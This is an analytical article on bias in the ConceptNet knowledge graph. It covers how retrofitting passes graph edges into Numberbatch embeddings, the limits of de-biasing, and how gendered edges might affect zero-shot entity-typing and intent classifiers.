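The University of Southern California, where the researchers worked, announced the results under a headline that they had found bias in "up to 38.6% of 'facts' used by AI". In a subheading of that article, *That's Just Common Sense*, Gruet (2022) also writes that more than a third of the facts are biased. Readers could easily take this to be about ConceptNet, which Gruet introduces as the most popular database of its kind, but ConceptNet's figures were 3.4% and 4.5%.

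The 38.6% applies to about 30,000 GenericsKB sentences on the chosen groups. Mehrabi and colleagues drew these from a subset of 1,020,868 statements, so they tested about 3% of it, and the roughly 11,000 loaded sentences are about 1% of that subset. They selected only sentences about groups of people, so the result doesn't show the rate among statements about trees or hammers, which is probably not worth measuring.

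The figure also includes favourable statements and the classifier's mistakes. Those mistakes are common on GenericsKB, where Regard agreed with the crowdworkers on only 60.9% of the sentences. The crowdworkers judged that two thirds of the sentences it flagged as prejudiced were not.

Gruet does give the correct range further down, from 3.4% for ConceptNet to 38.6% for GenericsKB, and mentions that the biases were both positive and negative. A more accurate headline would have been that a classifier rated 38.6% of one database's sentences about certain groups as favourable or unfavourable.

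### Is ConceptNet harsher about women than about men?

Published accounts of the gender results conflict. Mehrabi and colleagues refer to severe disparities among the gender words. Kraft and Usbeck say the same study found no significant difference for gender, and Gruet reports that "women are seen more negatively than men".

The figures do not clearly support any of these readings. On average, 95.5% of a gender word's triples were neutral by sentiment and 94.1% by regard. The standard deviation of these shares was about 3 points for sentiment and 1.4 for regard, the smallest regard figure of any category. That fits Kraft and Usbeck's reading best. But the share of neutral triples doesn't show whether the others are praise or abuse. If 5% of the triples about men were compliments and 5% of those about women were insults, both groups would be 95% neutral.

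Showing whether ConceptNet was more negative about women than men would require separate positive and negative averages for the male and female words, preferably with a significance test. Mehrabi and colleagues published neither. The insults in the word cloud for "female" lend some support to Gruet's version, but there is no word cloud for "male". It seems fair to say that ConceptNet 5.7 contained insults against women, and that nobody has shown whether it was more negative about them overall.

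*On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP* (2021) warns that a model can be biased even if its regard scores are equal across groups, partly because the classifier that assigns the scores may itself be biased. The result can also depend on the measure. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) used sentiment, regard and toxicity to score the same text about women and men, generated by GPT-2, an early language model. The three measures led to different conclusions about whether the model was biased.

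Later studies have mostly reused this measurement without repeating it on the graph. *Where Does Bias in Common Sense Knowledge Models Come From?* (Melotte, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022) uses sentiment and regard to test models trained on common-sense knowledge. Lee and Kim used the crowdworkers' labels to train new classifiers. One set of their results gives 68% accuracy and 46% precision on gender. A classifier that gave every sentence the same label and was right 68% of the time would get the same figures (0.68 × 0.68 is about 0.46). Another set gives 85.3% for gender, so that classifier may have learned something, but this still tests the classifier rather than counting biased edges in ConceptNet.

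Some claims about gender in ConceptNet aren't based on measurements. The survey *Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026) gives (doctor, IsA, male) and (nurse, IsA, female) as examples of stereotypes in the graph. It cites Speer and colleagues' general description of ConceptNet, which is not a study of bias. These edges may well exist, and anyone with a copy of the graph could check, but two examples can't show how common such edges are.

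Counting gendered edges would need a different method, one that checks whether an edge ties a role or activity to one gender, whatever its tone. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) takes a step in this direction by estimating from web text which everyday actions people associate with women or with men. The aim is to make these expectations explicit, because they can otherwise stay hidden among the ordinary facts in a common-sense collection.

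## How do ConceptNet's associations reach word embeddings and the classifiers built on them?

ConceptNet's associations reach word embeddings mainly through retrofitting, which moves the vectors (lists of numbers) for linked words closer together. An edge in the graph can therefore change the answers of a classifier that uses those vectors, even though the classifier never uses the graph directly. ConceptNet's developers build the Numberbatch embeddings this way, and in two tests these were less biased than embeddings made from text alone. But the developers also apply a de-biasing step, and neither test separates its effect from that of the edges, so the results don't show that the graph is free of bias.

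### How retrofitting moves a word

Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, start with vectors that someone has already learned from text, and adjust them using a graph of related words. The method looks for the new vectors that make this total as small as possible:

total = sum over all words i of [ αᵢ × (distance from qᵢ to q̂ᵢ)² + sum over neighbours j of βᵢⱼ × (distance from qᵢ to qⱼ)² ]

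Here q̂ᵢ is the word's original vector and qᵢ is its new one. The number αᵢ sets how strongly the word holds to its original position, and βᵢⱼ sets how strongly neighbour j attracts it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule for updating one word at a time:

new qᵢ = (αᵢ × q̂ᵢ + sum of βᵢⱼ × qⱼ) ÷ (αᵢ + sum of βᵢⱼ)

Each word's new position is a weighted average of its original position and its neighbours' positions. The program goes through the whole vocabulary about ten times, after which the vectors hardly move.

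Suppose that each word's vector is one number instead of hundreds, that 0 is neutral, that a slur is at -1, and that every α and β is 1. The name of a group starts at 0, and its only edge leads to the slur. Its new position is (0 - 1) ÷ 2 = -0.5, halfway to the slur. If the name has nine more neighbours, all at 0, the sum is still -1, but the program divides it by 11, so the name moves only to about -0.09.

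The slur also moves towards the group's name. If none of these words has other edges and the program repeats the update until nothing changes, the name ends up at -0.33 in the first case and about -0.08 in the second.

Offensive associations therefore most affect words with few neighbours. One slur can dominate the embedding of a word with two or three neighbours but makes little difference to one with a thousand.

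How far a word moves also depends on how its edges are weighted. Faruqui and colleagues divide the weight of each edge by the word's number of neighbours, so that all the neighbours together count as much as the original vector, which would move the name with ten neighbours to -0.05. Speer and colleagues use ConceptNet's edge weights instead, so a single edge of weight 2 to the slur would move the name to -0.67.

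The formula does not use the edge's label, so at equal weight (lawyer, RelatedTo, dishonest) brings the two words together as much as (lawyer, Synonym, dishonest) would, although the first is a much weaker statement. Numberbatch's developers do leave out edges with negative relations, such as Antonym, which would otherwise bring opposites together.

Faruqui and colleagues also showed that such changes carry over to a classifier. They trained one to rate film reviews as positive or negative from the average of the words' vectors. With GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings learned from text, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 81.2% after they retrofitted the vectors to a database of paraphrases. The classifier and the reviews were the same, so the small gain must have come from the database's edges. Harmful edges can presumably affect classifiers in the same way.

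### Words known only from the graph

The original method can only adjust words that already have a vector. Speer and colleagues extended it to words that appear in ConceptNet but not in the text-based embeddings by setting α to zero for them, which places each one at the weighted average of its neighbours. After one update, a word with one neighbour at -1 and two at 0 ends up at -0.33 if it had no vector, and at -0.25 if it started with a vector at 0.

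The actual build differs from the one-edge example above because the developers leave out nodes with fewer than three edges before retrofitting. A word that is common in text but has only one or two edges keeps its text-based vector, so its neighbours don't affect it. A rare word without a text-based vector later gets the plain average of its neighbours' vectors. If its only neighbour is a slur, it gets the slur's own vector and ends up at -1 instead of -0.5.

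Words in other languages can depend on the graph even more. Speer and Lowry-Duda (2017), in *ConceptNet at SemEval-2017 Task 2*, describe a version of Numberbatch that they entered in a word-similarity competition. Its text-based embeddings were all English, so every vector in the other languages came from ConceptNet's links. A French slur linked mainly to the English name of a group would therefore get a vector close to that name's. The developers have since added film subtitles in several languages, which should reduce this dependence.

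Speer and Lowry-Duda's system won both parts of the competition, but without its methods for giving unknown words a vector, its score on the single-language part would have dropped from 0.743 to 0.641. One of these methods uses the vectors of the word's neighbours in the graph. Another removes letters from the end of the word until the rest matches the beginning of some known words, then averages their vectors. This could in principle place a harmless word near an unrelated insult that starts with the same letters, though Speer and Lowry-Duda report no such case.

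At first, users needed a copy of the graph to borrow vectors from neighbouring words, and many skipped this step. The 2019 release, Numberbatch 19.08, added precomputed vectors for more words to the download. This is more convenient, but users now get vectors that depend on particular edges they never see.

ConceptNet's documentation still recommends version 19.08 of the embeddings, which the developers built from ConceptNet 5.7. The filter they added in ConceptNet 5.8 therefore does not affect the embeddings most people are likely to download.

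### How a harmless word list produced a racist classifier

ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, a 2017 tutorial by the developer Robyn Speer, follows bias from embeddings into a classifier. The steps are deliberately ordinary:

1. Download GloVe embeddings learned from web pages.
2. Look up the vectors of the words on a published list of positive and negative words.
3. Train a classifier on 90% of these words to tell the positive ones from the negative ones.
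4. Score a sentence by averaging the classifier's scores for its words.

The classifier was right 95% of the time on the 10% of words that Speer had held back. Its scores are log odds, so a score of zero means it assigns equal probability to positive and negative.

Speer then tried some neutral sentences. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, the same sentence about Chinese food scored 1.41, and the one about Mexican food scored 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23, while "My name is Shaniqua" scored -0.47.

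Averaging over four words makes the difference between the names look smaller than it is. Only the name changes, so the classifier's score for "Emily" alone must be about 10.8 higher than its score for "Shaniqua", roughly the gap between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (-4.0) in the same tutorial.

The word list taught the classifier only to tell positive words from negative ones. Its ratings of the names came from their positions in the embeddings, which reflect the sort of text the names appear in. Adding 800 neutral words to the training data and weighting them heavily made little difference.

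To measure the problem, Speer scored 153 first names typical of four groups, which the tutorial labels White, Black, Hispanic and Arab/Muslim. The F-value of these scores compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them, so a lower value means less bias. With GloVe it was 13.0, and a name's group explained about 21% of the variation in scores. Word2vec, a popular set of embeddings that Google trained on news articles, did slightly worse, with an F-value of 15.6.

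With Numberbatch, the F-value was only 3.8, and by the same calculation, a name's group explained about 7% of the variation. The difference was still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012), and Speer says the problem is smaller but not solved.

Anyone who repeats this comparison needs the corrected file, version 17.04b. According to ConceptNet's *Bugfix*, the first English-only download of version 17.04 paired its vectors with the wrong words, so the file was meaningless.

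Accuracy on the held-back words rose to 97.5% with Numberbatch, and Speer concluded that there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The result shows that one set of embeddings can be both more accurate and fairer than another, but it doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy from de-biasing. Numberbatch also differs from GloVe in other ways, including its use of the graph, so de-biasing might have lowered accuracy a little while the graph raised it by more.

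A 2020 study by Gaut and colleagues, as summarised by Kraft and Usbeck, gives some reason for doubt. It tested three remedies for gender bias in a program that extracts relations between people and things from text, including de-biasing the word embeddings. The only remedy that reduced bias without making the program worse was cutting the training data so that men and women appeared equally often.

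### An independent test

The developers used Speer's lists of names to check for bias while building Numberbatch, so a test by someone else is more convincing. In *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), Sweeney and Najafian used the same list of positive and negative words but a different measure, Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB).

They train a classifier to estimate the probability that a word is negative, then apply it to words for nationalities or religions, which ought to be neutral. Next they divide each probability by the sum of all of them, which gives each group a share p of the total negativity. If there are t groups and the classifier treats them alike, every share is 1/t. RNSB measures how far the actual shares are from this:

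RNSB = sum over all groups of p × log(p × t)

Suppose there are two groups, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Their shares are 0.75 and 0.25, and RNSB is about 0.13 with natural logarithms. Like the disparity score of Mehrabi and colleagues, RNSB measures unequal treatment, not the amount of hostility, so it would be zero if both probabilities were 0.9.

The table puts these results next to Speer's. Lower values are better in every row except accuracy.

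| | GloVe | word2vec | Numberbatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sentiment words (Speer) | 95.0% | 94.3% | 97.5% |
| F-value for names (Speer) | 13.0 | 15.6 | 3.8 |
| RNSB, national origin (Sweeney and Najafian) | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| RNSB, religion (Sweeney and Najafian) | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

Sweeney and Najafian describe Numberbatch's bias as an order of magnitude lower than that of the other two embeddings, which is true of three of the four comparisons. The exception is the comparison with word2vec on religion, where Numberbatch's score is only about three and a half times lower.

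### Why was Numberbatch less biased?

Numberbatch embeddings, which are built with ConceptNet, did better in Sweeney and Najafian's tests than embeddings built without it. Sweeney and Najafian credit the curated sources that Numberbatch includes, but they don't mention that it has had an explicit de-biasing step since version 17.04. They don't name the version they tested, but they cite the announcement of 17.04, so they probably used embeddings that the developers had already de-biased.

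The graph may also account for some of the reduction in RNSB. Mehrabi and colleagues' classifiers rated most triples about social groups as neutral, and the names of nationalities probably share many neutral neighbours, such as words for people, places and languages. Retrofitting would then make these names more alike, which lowers RNSB. Speer and colleagues noticed that all vectors similarly tend to move towards highly connected words such as "person", so they subtract the average vector afterwards to keep words distinguishable.

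If this is right, the graph can reduce bias on average and still harm the embeddings of particular words. A common nationality term with hundreds of neighbours would become more neutral, while a rare name for a small ethnic group might move towards a slur. RNSB would not detect this, because Sweeney and Najafian tested only the most frequent terms. Like other measures of tone, it would also not detect gendered edges.

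A fairly easy experiment could separate the two explanations. ConceptNet's documentation lists version 17.02, from two months before the first de-biased release, so someone could run both tests on 17.02 and on the corrected 17.04. If 17.02 did about as well, the graph and the mix of text sources would explain most of the result. Rebuilding one version with only the de-biasing step switched off would be an even better test.

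### What the de-biasing step does

The step builds on a method for removing gender stereotypes that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) present in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They found that much of the gender bias in an embedding lies along one direction, which they estimate from differences between pairs such as "he" and "she". For a word that isn't gendered by definition, the method subtracts the part of its vector that lies in this direction:

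new vector = old vector - (old vector · g) × g

where g is the gender direction, with length 1, and the dot stands for the dot product. If the first of two numbers were gender and "nurse" were at (-0.6, 0.8), it would move to (0, 0.8). The method also adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally close to both.

Speer generalised this to several kinds of prejudice at once. ConceptNet's code uses lists of words for women and men, ethnicities and nationalities, and beliefs, and a list of cultural prejudices to remove. In a later post for Luminoso, the company behind Numberbatch, Speer says the step also corrects for the large amount of pornography on the web, which gives ordinary words for people a sexual meaning. So much of the step's purpose is to repair damage from text rather than from the graph.

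The code also tests whether the de-biasing worked. For gender, it uses 38 pairs of words that crowdworkers considered stereotyped, such as "interior designer" and "architect". For ethnicity and religion, it takes words such as "lazy", "studious" and "violent" and checks whether any group is much closer to them than the average group. The developers kept these words and pairs out of the lists used for de-biasing, so the test measures whether the correction extends beyond the examples it used.

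### Does de-biasing remove the bias or hide it?

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argue that methods like this mostly hide gender bias. After de-biasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The method removes one direction and leaves most distances between words unchanged, so stereotypically female words stay close to each other.

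Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in an embedding and had a program sort them, unlabeled, into two clusters. Before de-biasing, the clusters matched the words' original bias 99.9% of the time. After de-biasing with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, they still matched 92.5% of the time. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the bias of 4,000 others. De-biasing reduced its accuracy only from 98.3% to 88.9%. A second de-biasing method, which works during training, gave similar results.

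Suppose a company trains a program to sort job applications using its past decisions, which favoured men. Even without the word "she", the program can learn to reject women by rejecting applications that contain some of the words more common in women's applications. The embedding will extend this to other such words.

Gonen and Goldberg did not test Numberbatch, but their objection probably applies to it, since its de-biasing extends one of the methods they tested. ConceptNet's own gender test can't rule this out, because it measures only how far the pairs differ along a gender direction. The graph's edges may make the problem worse. If they link "nurse" to other jobs that people associate with women, retrofitting brings these words closer together, and subtracting a gender direction doesn't separate them again.

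According to ConceptNet's announcement of Numberbatch 19.08, "algorithmic de-biasing is insufficient to solve the problem" but still worth doing. This agrees with Gonen and Goldberg's general point, though the announcement doesn't mention them. It also presents RNSB as a fairer test because RNSB doesn't assume that bias must show up in a linear projection. This is only partly right, because although RNSB doesn't need a gender direction, its logistic regression classifier also reads the embedding along a single direction, the one that best separates negative words from positive ones.

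In the Luminoso post, Speer calls the term "de-biasing" "somewhat overpromising", since no algorithm can turn people's flawed data into something objective. Speer also worries that the 2017 tutorial ended too neatly, as though using ConceptNet solved the problem. This seems reasonable. A partial correction is better than none as long as users still test their own systems.

Equal sentiment scores evidently don't guarantee equal treatment in another task. In a 2020 study that Kraft and Usbeck describe, Mishra and colleagues put names typical of different ethnicities and genders into template sentences and checked whether several systems recognised them as names. On average, the systems recognised non-white names less well. The system that used ConceptNet's Numberbatch embeddings varied strongly in accuracy, even though those embeddings had been de-biased for gender and ethnicity. A system that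 used ELMo, a set of embeddings built without a graph, showed the least bias.

### Are embeddings from a graph alone less biased?

One way to isolate a graph's effect is to build embeddings from it without any ordinary text. Speer and colleagues did this with ConceptNet, but they evaluated the embeddings on word meaning, not bias.

The nearest substitute is a study of DBnary, a database extracted from Wiktionary, which also supplied most of ConceptNet's edges. In *DBnary2Vec* (2023), Vuth and Sérrasset turned the English part of DBnary into two graphs. One connects entries through relations such as synonymy, and the other connects words that appear next to each other in definitions. They trained three kinds of embeddings on each graph and compared these with word2vec embeddings trained on the same definitions. They did not de-bias any of the embeddings.

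Word2vec ranked worst overall on four measures of gender and religious bias. Its RNSB was 0.160 for gender and 0.109 for religion, while the six graph embeddings scored 0.019 to 0.061 for gender and 0.019 to 0.074 for religion. But one set of embeddings from the graph of links scored worse than word2vec on two of the four measures of gender bias.

This is some evidence that dictionary graphs produce less biased embeddings even without de-biasing. But the two least biased sets also matched people's ratings of word similarity least well, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.23 on a standard set of word pairs, compared with 0.63 for word2vec. They may be less biased partly because embeddings that capture little about words also capture few stereotypes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the embeddings from the graph of definitions ranked better than word2vec on bias and slightly better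 on two practical tasks, tagging parts of speech and recognising names.

In the same study, a model completing the analogy "man is to king as woman is to" ranked a term for a sexual act first, just ahead of "queen". Vuth and Sérrasset traced this to a single synonym link between the term and one slang sense of "queen". The link is presumably correct for that sense, so the error is another result of combining a word's meanings. A bias score averaged over lists of common words would not reveal it.

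Most other research on graph embeddings concerns encyclopaedic graphs such as Wikidata and Freebase, whose nodes include real people. Kraft and Usbeck describe a method by Fisher and colleagues (2020) that moves a person's vector one training step towards "male". If the model then scores the person as more likely to be a doctor, it associates the profession with men. The profession's bias score is the average size of this change in likelihood across everyone in the graph. A later study found that these scores are not comparable between kinds of embeddings, so they are useful only for comparing biases within one kind.

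Embeddings can also exaggerate a graph's imbalances. According to Kraft and Usbeck, Bourli and Pitoura (2020) compared a model's gender bias with the frequencies in Wikidata and found that the model had amplified the bias. The model's strongest analogy was that woman is to fashion model as man is to businessperson. In Wikidata, about 70% of the people are men and 20% are women, partly because Wikipedia's coverage favours men. ConceptNet has few entries for individual people, so this problem doesn't carry over directly, but its edges between genders and jobs could cause a similar one.

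Attempts to remove bias from graph embeddings have had mixed results. Radstok and colleagues (2021) added more women to the training data, and the model predicted more women in common occupations, but the gap between its predictions and the data widened. Fisher and colleagues trained a model to keep its vectors from revealing attributes such as religion, but some bias remained, probably because other information in the vectors still indicated the attribute. Arduini and colleagues (2020) had more success. After they applied their method, a classifier could predict a person's gender from the vector hardly better than chance, while another could still predict the person's occupation as well as before.

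Du and colleagues (2022) estimated how much individual triples in Freebase contributed to gender bias. Much of the bias came from triples that mention gender and from triples whose nodes have few connections. Removing the most influential triples reduced bias more than removing triples at random. Their embeddings don't use retrofitting, but the finding about nodes with few connections is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which an edge has the most effect on a word that has few others.

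## Can a gendered edge change what an entity-typing model predicts?

A gendered edge could make an entity-typing model less likely to label a woman as a politician, but no published study appears to have measured this effect. Nayak and Bach (2020) raise the concern in the broader-impact statement of *Zero-Shot Learning with Common Sense Knowledge Graphs*. Their model, ZSL-KG, uses ConceptNet to recognise categories for which it has seen no labelled examples. They note that ConceptNet links "politician" to "statesman" and warn that such edges could bring gender bias into the model.

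Earlier in the same paper, Nayak and Bach use "statesman", "mayor" and "town hall" to illustrate how much useful information the graph holds about politicians. A model could learn from the "statesman" edge what a politician is and also pick up the idea that politicians are men. Nayak and Bach cite the offensive-term filter in ConceptNet 5.8 as a remedy, but the filter would probably keep "statesman" because it isn't a slur.

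### How ZSL-KG decides whether someone is a politician

One of the sample sentences in the 2020 version mentions work sessions with "Rep. Tina Orwall", who sponsors a compensation statute. The correct labels for the name are "person" and "politician". To decide whether a label applies, the model computes one vector for the category and another for the name in its sentence, then compares them:

1. **Find the node.** The program maps the category "politician" to the ConceptNet node for that word, and can merge it with the narrower node for the noun.
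2. **Collect the neighbourhood.** It takes every node with an edge to "politician", and every node with an edge to one of those. It drops concepts that aren't English and treats all edges as working in both directions.
3. **Choose the neighbours.** The program takes random walks through the graph, 20 steps long with 10 restarts, and counts how often they reach each nearby node. It keeps the 50 nodes that the walks reach most often at the first hop and 100 at the second.
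4. **Give each node a starting vector.** This is the GloVe vector for its word, or the average of the GloVe vectors if the node is a phrase.
5. **Combine the vectors.** A graph neural network, which computes a node's vector from those of its neighbours, does this in two layers, one for each hop. In each layer, the neighbours' vectors first adjust to one another through an attention mechanism, and the network then averages them. The result is a vector of 128 numbers for the category.
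6. **Represent the name and its sentence.** The model averages the GloVe vectors of the words in the name and adds a summary of the words before and after it.
7. **Score the match.** If x is the vector for the name in its sentence and c is the vector for the category, then

score = xᵀWc

W is a grid of weights that the model learns in training. The formula, called a bilinear product, multiplies every number in x by every number in c, and W sets how much each product counts. The model converts each category's score to a probability and assigns every category whose probability is at least 0.5.

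The name affects x, so the model has some information about gender even if the sentence contains no "she" or "her". If one part of x differs between men's and women's names, and "statesman" changes a related part of c, W could weight the product of those two parts so that men score higher. W could also give that product no weight, and the edge would then affect men's and women's scores equally.

For a new category, the model computes c from the graph and uses the weights it learned on other categories, so it has no labelled examples of women to correct a misleading edge.

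The standard version of ZSL-KG doesn't use the relation labels, so it makes no difference whether the graph lists "statesman" as a synonym of "politician" or only as a related word.

### A small invented example

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The first measures how political something is, and the second is positive for male and negative for female. Suppose also that the network computes the vector for the category "politician" by averaging that node's vector with those of three other nodes, "mayor", "town hall" and "statesman". "Statesman" is at (1, 1) and the other three are at (1, 0), so the category's vector is (1, 0.25).

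Suppose W multiplies the matching numbers and adds the products. The second number is -1 for a sentence about a woman and 1 for a sentence about a man. If the rest of the sentence is strongly political, with a first number of 2, the woman's score is 2 - 0.25 = 1.75 and the man's is 2 + 0.25 = 2.25. The table compares these scores with those for a sentence that has hardly any political content, with a first number of 0.2.

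| Sentence | Edge to "statesman" | Woman's score | Man's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly political | Present | 1.75 (85%) | 2.25 (90%) |
| Strongly political | Deleted | 2.00 (88%) | 2.00 (88%) |
| Weakly political | Present | -0.05 (49%) | 0.45 (61%) |
| Weakly political | Deleted | 0.20 (55%) | 0.20 (55%) |

The edge lowers the woman's score equally in both sentences, but she loses the label only in the second. The sentence about Orwall is more like the first, since it contains both "Rep." and a statute. The edge would mostly cause errors in sentences with little evidence about someone's job.

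With 50 nodes instead of four, one "statesman" would move the category's second number only to 0.02. The woman's score in the weakly political sentence would be 0.18, or 54%, and she would keep the label. The effect would also shrink if the neighbours included "stateswoman", and it could disappear if the random walks didn't reach "statesman" often enough for the program to keep it.

Several gendered neighbours could undo this dilution. If 12 of the 50 nodes were words like "statesman" and "congressman", the second number would be 0.24 and the woman would be back at 49%. The real network's attention mechanism can also give some neighbours more influence than others. One gendered edge therefore seems unlikely to do much damage to a well-connected category like "politician". Damage seems more plausible from a cluster of gendered edges, or from a single one in a category with few neighbours.

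### What Nayak and Bach tested

Nayak and Bach measured accuracy but not bias. The journal version, Nayak and Bach (2022), has the same title and still uses ConceptNet 5.7, but no longer includes the warning in the text or appendices. A diagram that showed the neighbourhood of "politician" now shows that of "lawyer", with neighbours such as "judge", "court" and "advocate".

The main entity-typing results are for OntoNotes, a dataset with 72 categories, 32 of which have no training examples. Strict accuracy counts an answer as correct only if the model assigns exactly the right set of labels.

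| How the model represents a category | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|
| GloVe vectors of the words in its name | 41.72% |
| First paragraph of a Wikipedia article | 42.88% |
| WordNet, best earlier graph method | 42.64% |
| WordNet, ZSL-KG's network | 44.42% |
| ConceptNet, simple averaging network | 42.19% |
| ConceptNet, ZSL-KG's network | 45.21% |

ZSL-KG beat the best earlier WordNet method by about 2.6 points. Most of this gain came from its new network, which reached 44.42% even with WordNet. Switching that network from WordNet to ConceptNet added only 0.8 points. With a simpler network, ConceptNet did slightly worse than WordNet. On a second dataset, BBN, the switch to ConceptNet added 3.6 points, but ZSL-KG's results there varied a lot between training runs.

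Replacing ConceptNet with a smaller or cleaner graph might not reduce entity-typing accuracy much. WordNet isn't an obvious choice, though, because it also has gender bias.

None of these figures can show whether the model treats women and men alike, because opposite changes can cancel out in a single accuracy figure. Suppose four fifths of the people in a test set are men. If an edge raises accuracy by one point for men and lowers it by four points for women, overall accuracy doesn't change.

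### Why a gap between men and women wouldn't be enough

Even if ZSL-KG did give women lower scores for "politician", the edge might not be the reason. GloVe also has gender associations, and the model uses GloVe for both the names and the categories. If the GloVe vector for "politician" is closer to men's names than to women's, men could score higher even without ConceptNet. In the first row of the table, a model that represents categories only by the GloVe vectors of their names comes within 3.5 points of ZSL-KG, which suggests that GloVe accounts for much of ZSL-KG's performance.

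The training text is another possible cause. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) examined OntoNotes 5.0, the annotated text that the entity-typing dataset of the same name presumably draws on. More than 80% of the entities that the text refers to with a gendered pronoun were male, and mentions of men were more than twice as likely to contain a job title. A model trained on text like this could learn to associate men's names with occupations in general, and W would then extend that association to occupations it wasn't trained on, even if "statesman" were deleted.

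### The missing test

An experiment could separate the edge from these other causes by changing only the edge:

1. Train ZSL-KG on the full graph and then keep its weights fixed.
2. Delete the edge between "politician" and "statesman", choose the neighbours again, and compute a new vector for the category. This needs no retraining, because the network can run on a graph that differs from the one used in training.
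3. Write each test sentence in two versions, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and change the pronouns and titles to match.
4. Score both versions with the old category vector and with the new one.

The result is a difference between two gaps:

effect of the edge = (man's score - woman's score, with the edge) - (man's score - woman's score, without it)

If GloVe adds 0.3 to the gap in the four-node example, the gap is 0.8 with the edge and 0.3 without it, so the edge's effect is still 0.5. Subtracting one gap from the other removes any part that is the same in both conditions. Counting how many labels change would also be useful, since many differences in score will be too small to matter.

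If the men's names are common and the women's names are rare, the women's scores might be lower simply because GloVe has poor vectors for rare names. The pairing method in *It's All in the Name* (2019) would help here because it uses US Social Security records to match male and female names by how common they are and how strongly each is associated with one gender.

The experiment would also need a comparison with some harmless deletion, such as the edge to "mayor", because removing any neighbour lets another node into the top 50, which could change the scores for reasons unrelated to gender. The standard version of ZSL-KG would be a better choice for this test than an early version, because it doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours. The early version used an LSTM, which reads the neighbours one after another. Nayak and Bach later gave such a network the same animal photographs ten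 times with the neighbours in different orders, and its answer varied for about 17% of the photographs.

Deleting one edge may not remove "statesman" from the calculation, because the model can still reach the word at the second hop through another neighbour. A thorough experimenter would therefore also delete the node itself, and then all the gender-marked neighbours together. Retraining the model on each version of the graph would show whether the edges affect what the model learns as well as how it represents one category, but it would take several training runs per graph to tell a real effect from random variation.

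Researchers have already done each half of this experiment in other settings. For the names, Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, tested programs that find names in text and decide whether they refer to people. On 139 years of baby names from US census data, the programs failed to recognise a larger share of female names than male names as people. This task is close to entity typing, but the researchers did not vary a knowledge graph, so the result can't be traced to particular edges. The same is true of the test in which Fisher and colleagues moved people's vectors towards "male".

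*KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes nodes, edges and longer paths from a graph that a language model uses to answer questions, and records when the answer changes. In 128 examples from a medical question set, removing a path influenced the answer most in 57, removing a node in 41 and removing an edge in 30. These experiments did not involve gender, but they show that deleting a single edge can change an answer, at least when the graph is a main source of information for it.

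An earlier result suggests that one edge often has little effect. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) reports that some question-answering models kept performing well even after the researchers altered every edge in the graph. If a model hardly uses its graph, a gendered edge can't do much harm. But this result is also about overall accuracy, which could stay high while some answers change.

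### Other classifiers that use ConceptNet

Papers on other classifiers either mention the risk without measuring it or don't discuss it. In *Great Truths are Always Simple*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) add ConceptNet to language models that answer multiple-choice questions. They acknowledge in their ethics section that common-sense graphs are likely to contain biased concepts, but consider a full analysis "outside of the scope of this work". They suggest filtering out biased concepts when selecting the part of the graph relevant to a question. This seems sensible, but they did not try it.

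Their experiments give some evidence about which edges could matter. The graph component still worked well when they shrank each node's vector to a single number, but it did much worse when they removed a large share of the links. They therefore built a system that finds paths of up to two edges between the concepts in a question and those in a possible answer. It records only the relations along each path and whether each node comes from the question, the answer or neither, not which words the nodes stand for.

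In this system, a path through "statesman" counts as much as the same kind of path through "stateswoman", so the politician example would mostly be harmless. Gendered edges could still have an effect if, for example, the graph had an edge from "nurse" to "woman" but none to "man", because "woman" would then have a path to a question about a nurse that "man" lacked. The effect would also depend on the relation. In Jiang and colleagues' examples, the system assigns low values to paths made of vague relations such as RelatedTo, and higher values to more specific ones such as Causes and CapableOf.

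Voice assistants use intent classifiers to work out what a user wants, such as playing a song or booking a table. *Generalized Zero-shot Intent Detection via Commonsense Knowledge* (Siddique, Jamour and colleagues, 2021) splits an intent such as "FindRestaurant" into an action and an object. Its system estimates how likely each of 35 ConceptNet relations is to hold between the action or object and each phrase in the user's request, then keeps the highest estimate for each relation.

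Because this method takes a maximum, one strong association can bias the result however many neutral phrases the request contains, whereas ZSL-KG dilutes a bad edge by averaging over many neighbours. Deleting an edge might not remove the association, because the estimates come from a model that Siddique and colleagues trained to predict missing edges, and it could predict the deleted edge from similar ones. The edge-deletion test would therefore have to include retraining this model.

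The graph also strongly affects the system's answers. SNIPS is a standard set of requests to voice assistants. On its unseen intents, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.24 without the graph features, 0.71 with only the graph features, and 0.91 with all the features. On the same dataset, Nayak and Bach's network was right 89% of the time with ConceptNet but 42% with WordNet, which is worse than guessing between the two possible intents.

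Siddique and colleagues report accuracy and F1 scores. They use "bias" to mean a classifier's tendency to choose intents it saw in training. Gender probably matters little for most requests to play a song or find a restaurant. The same method would be more worrying in a classifier that sorts messages about people, such as complaints or job enquiries.

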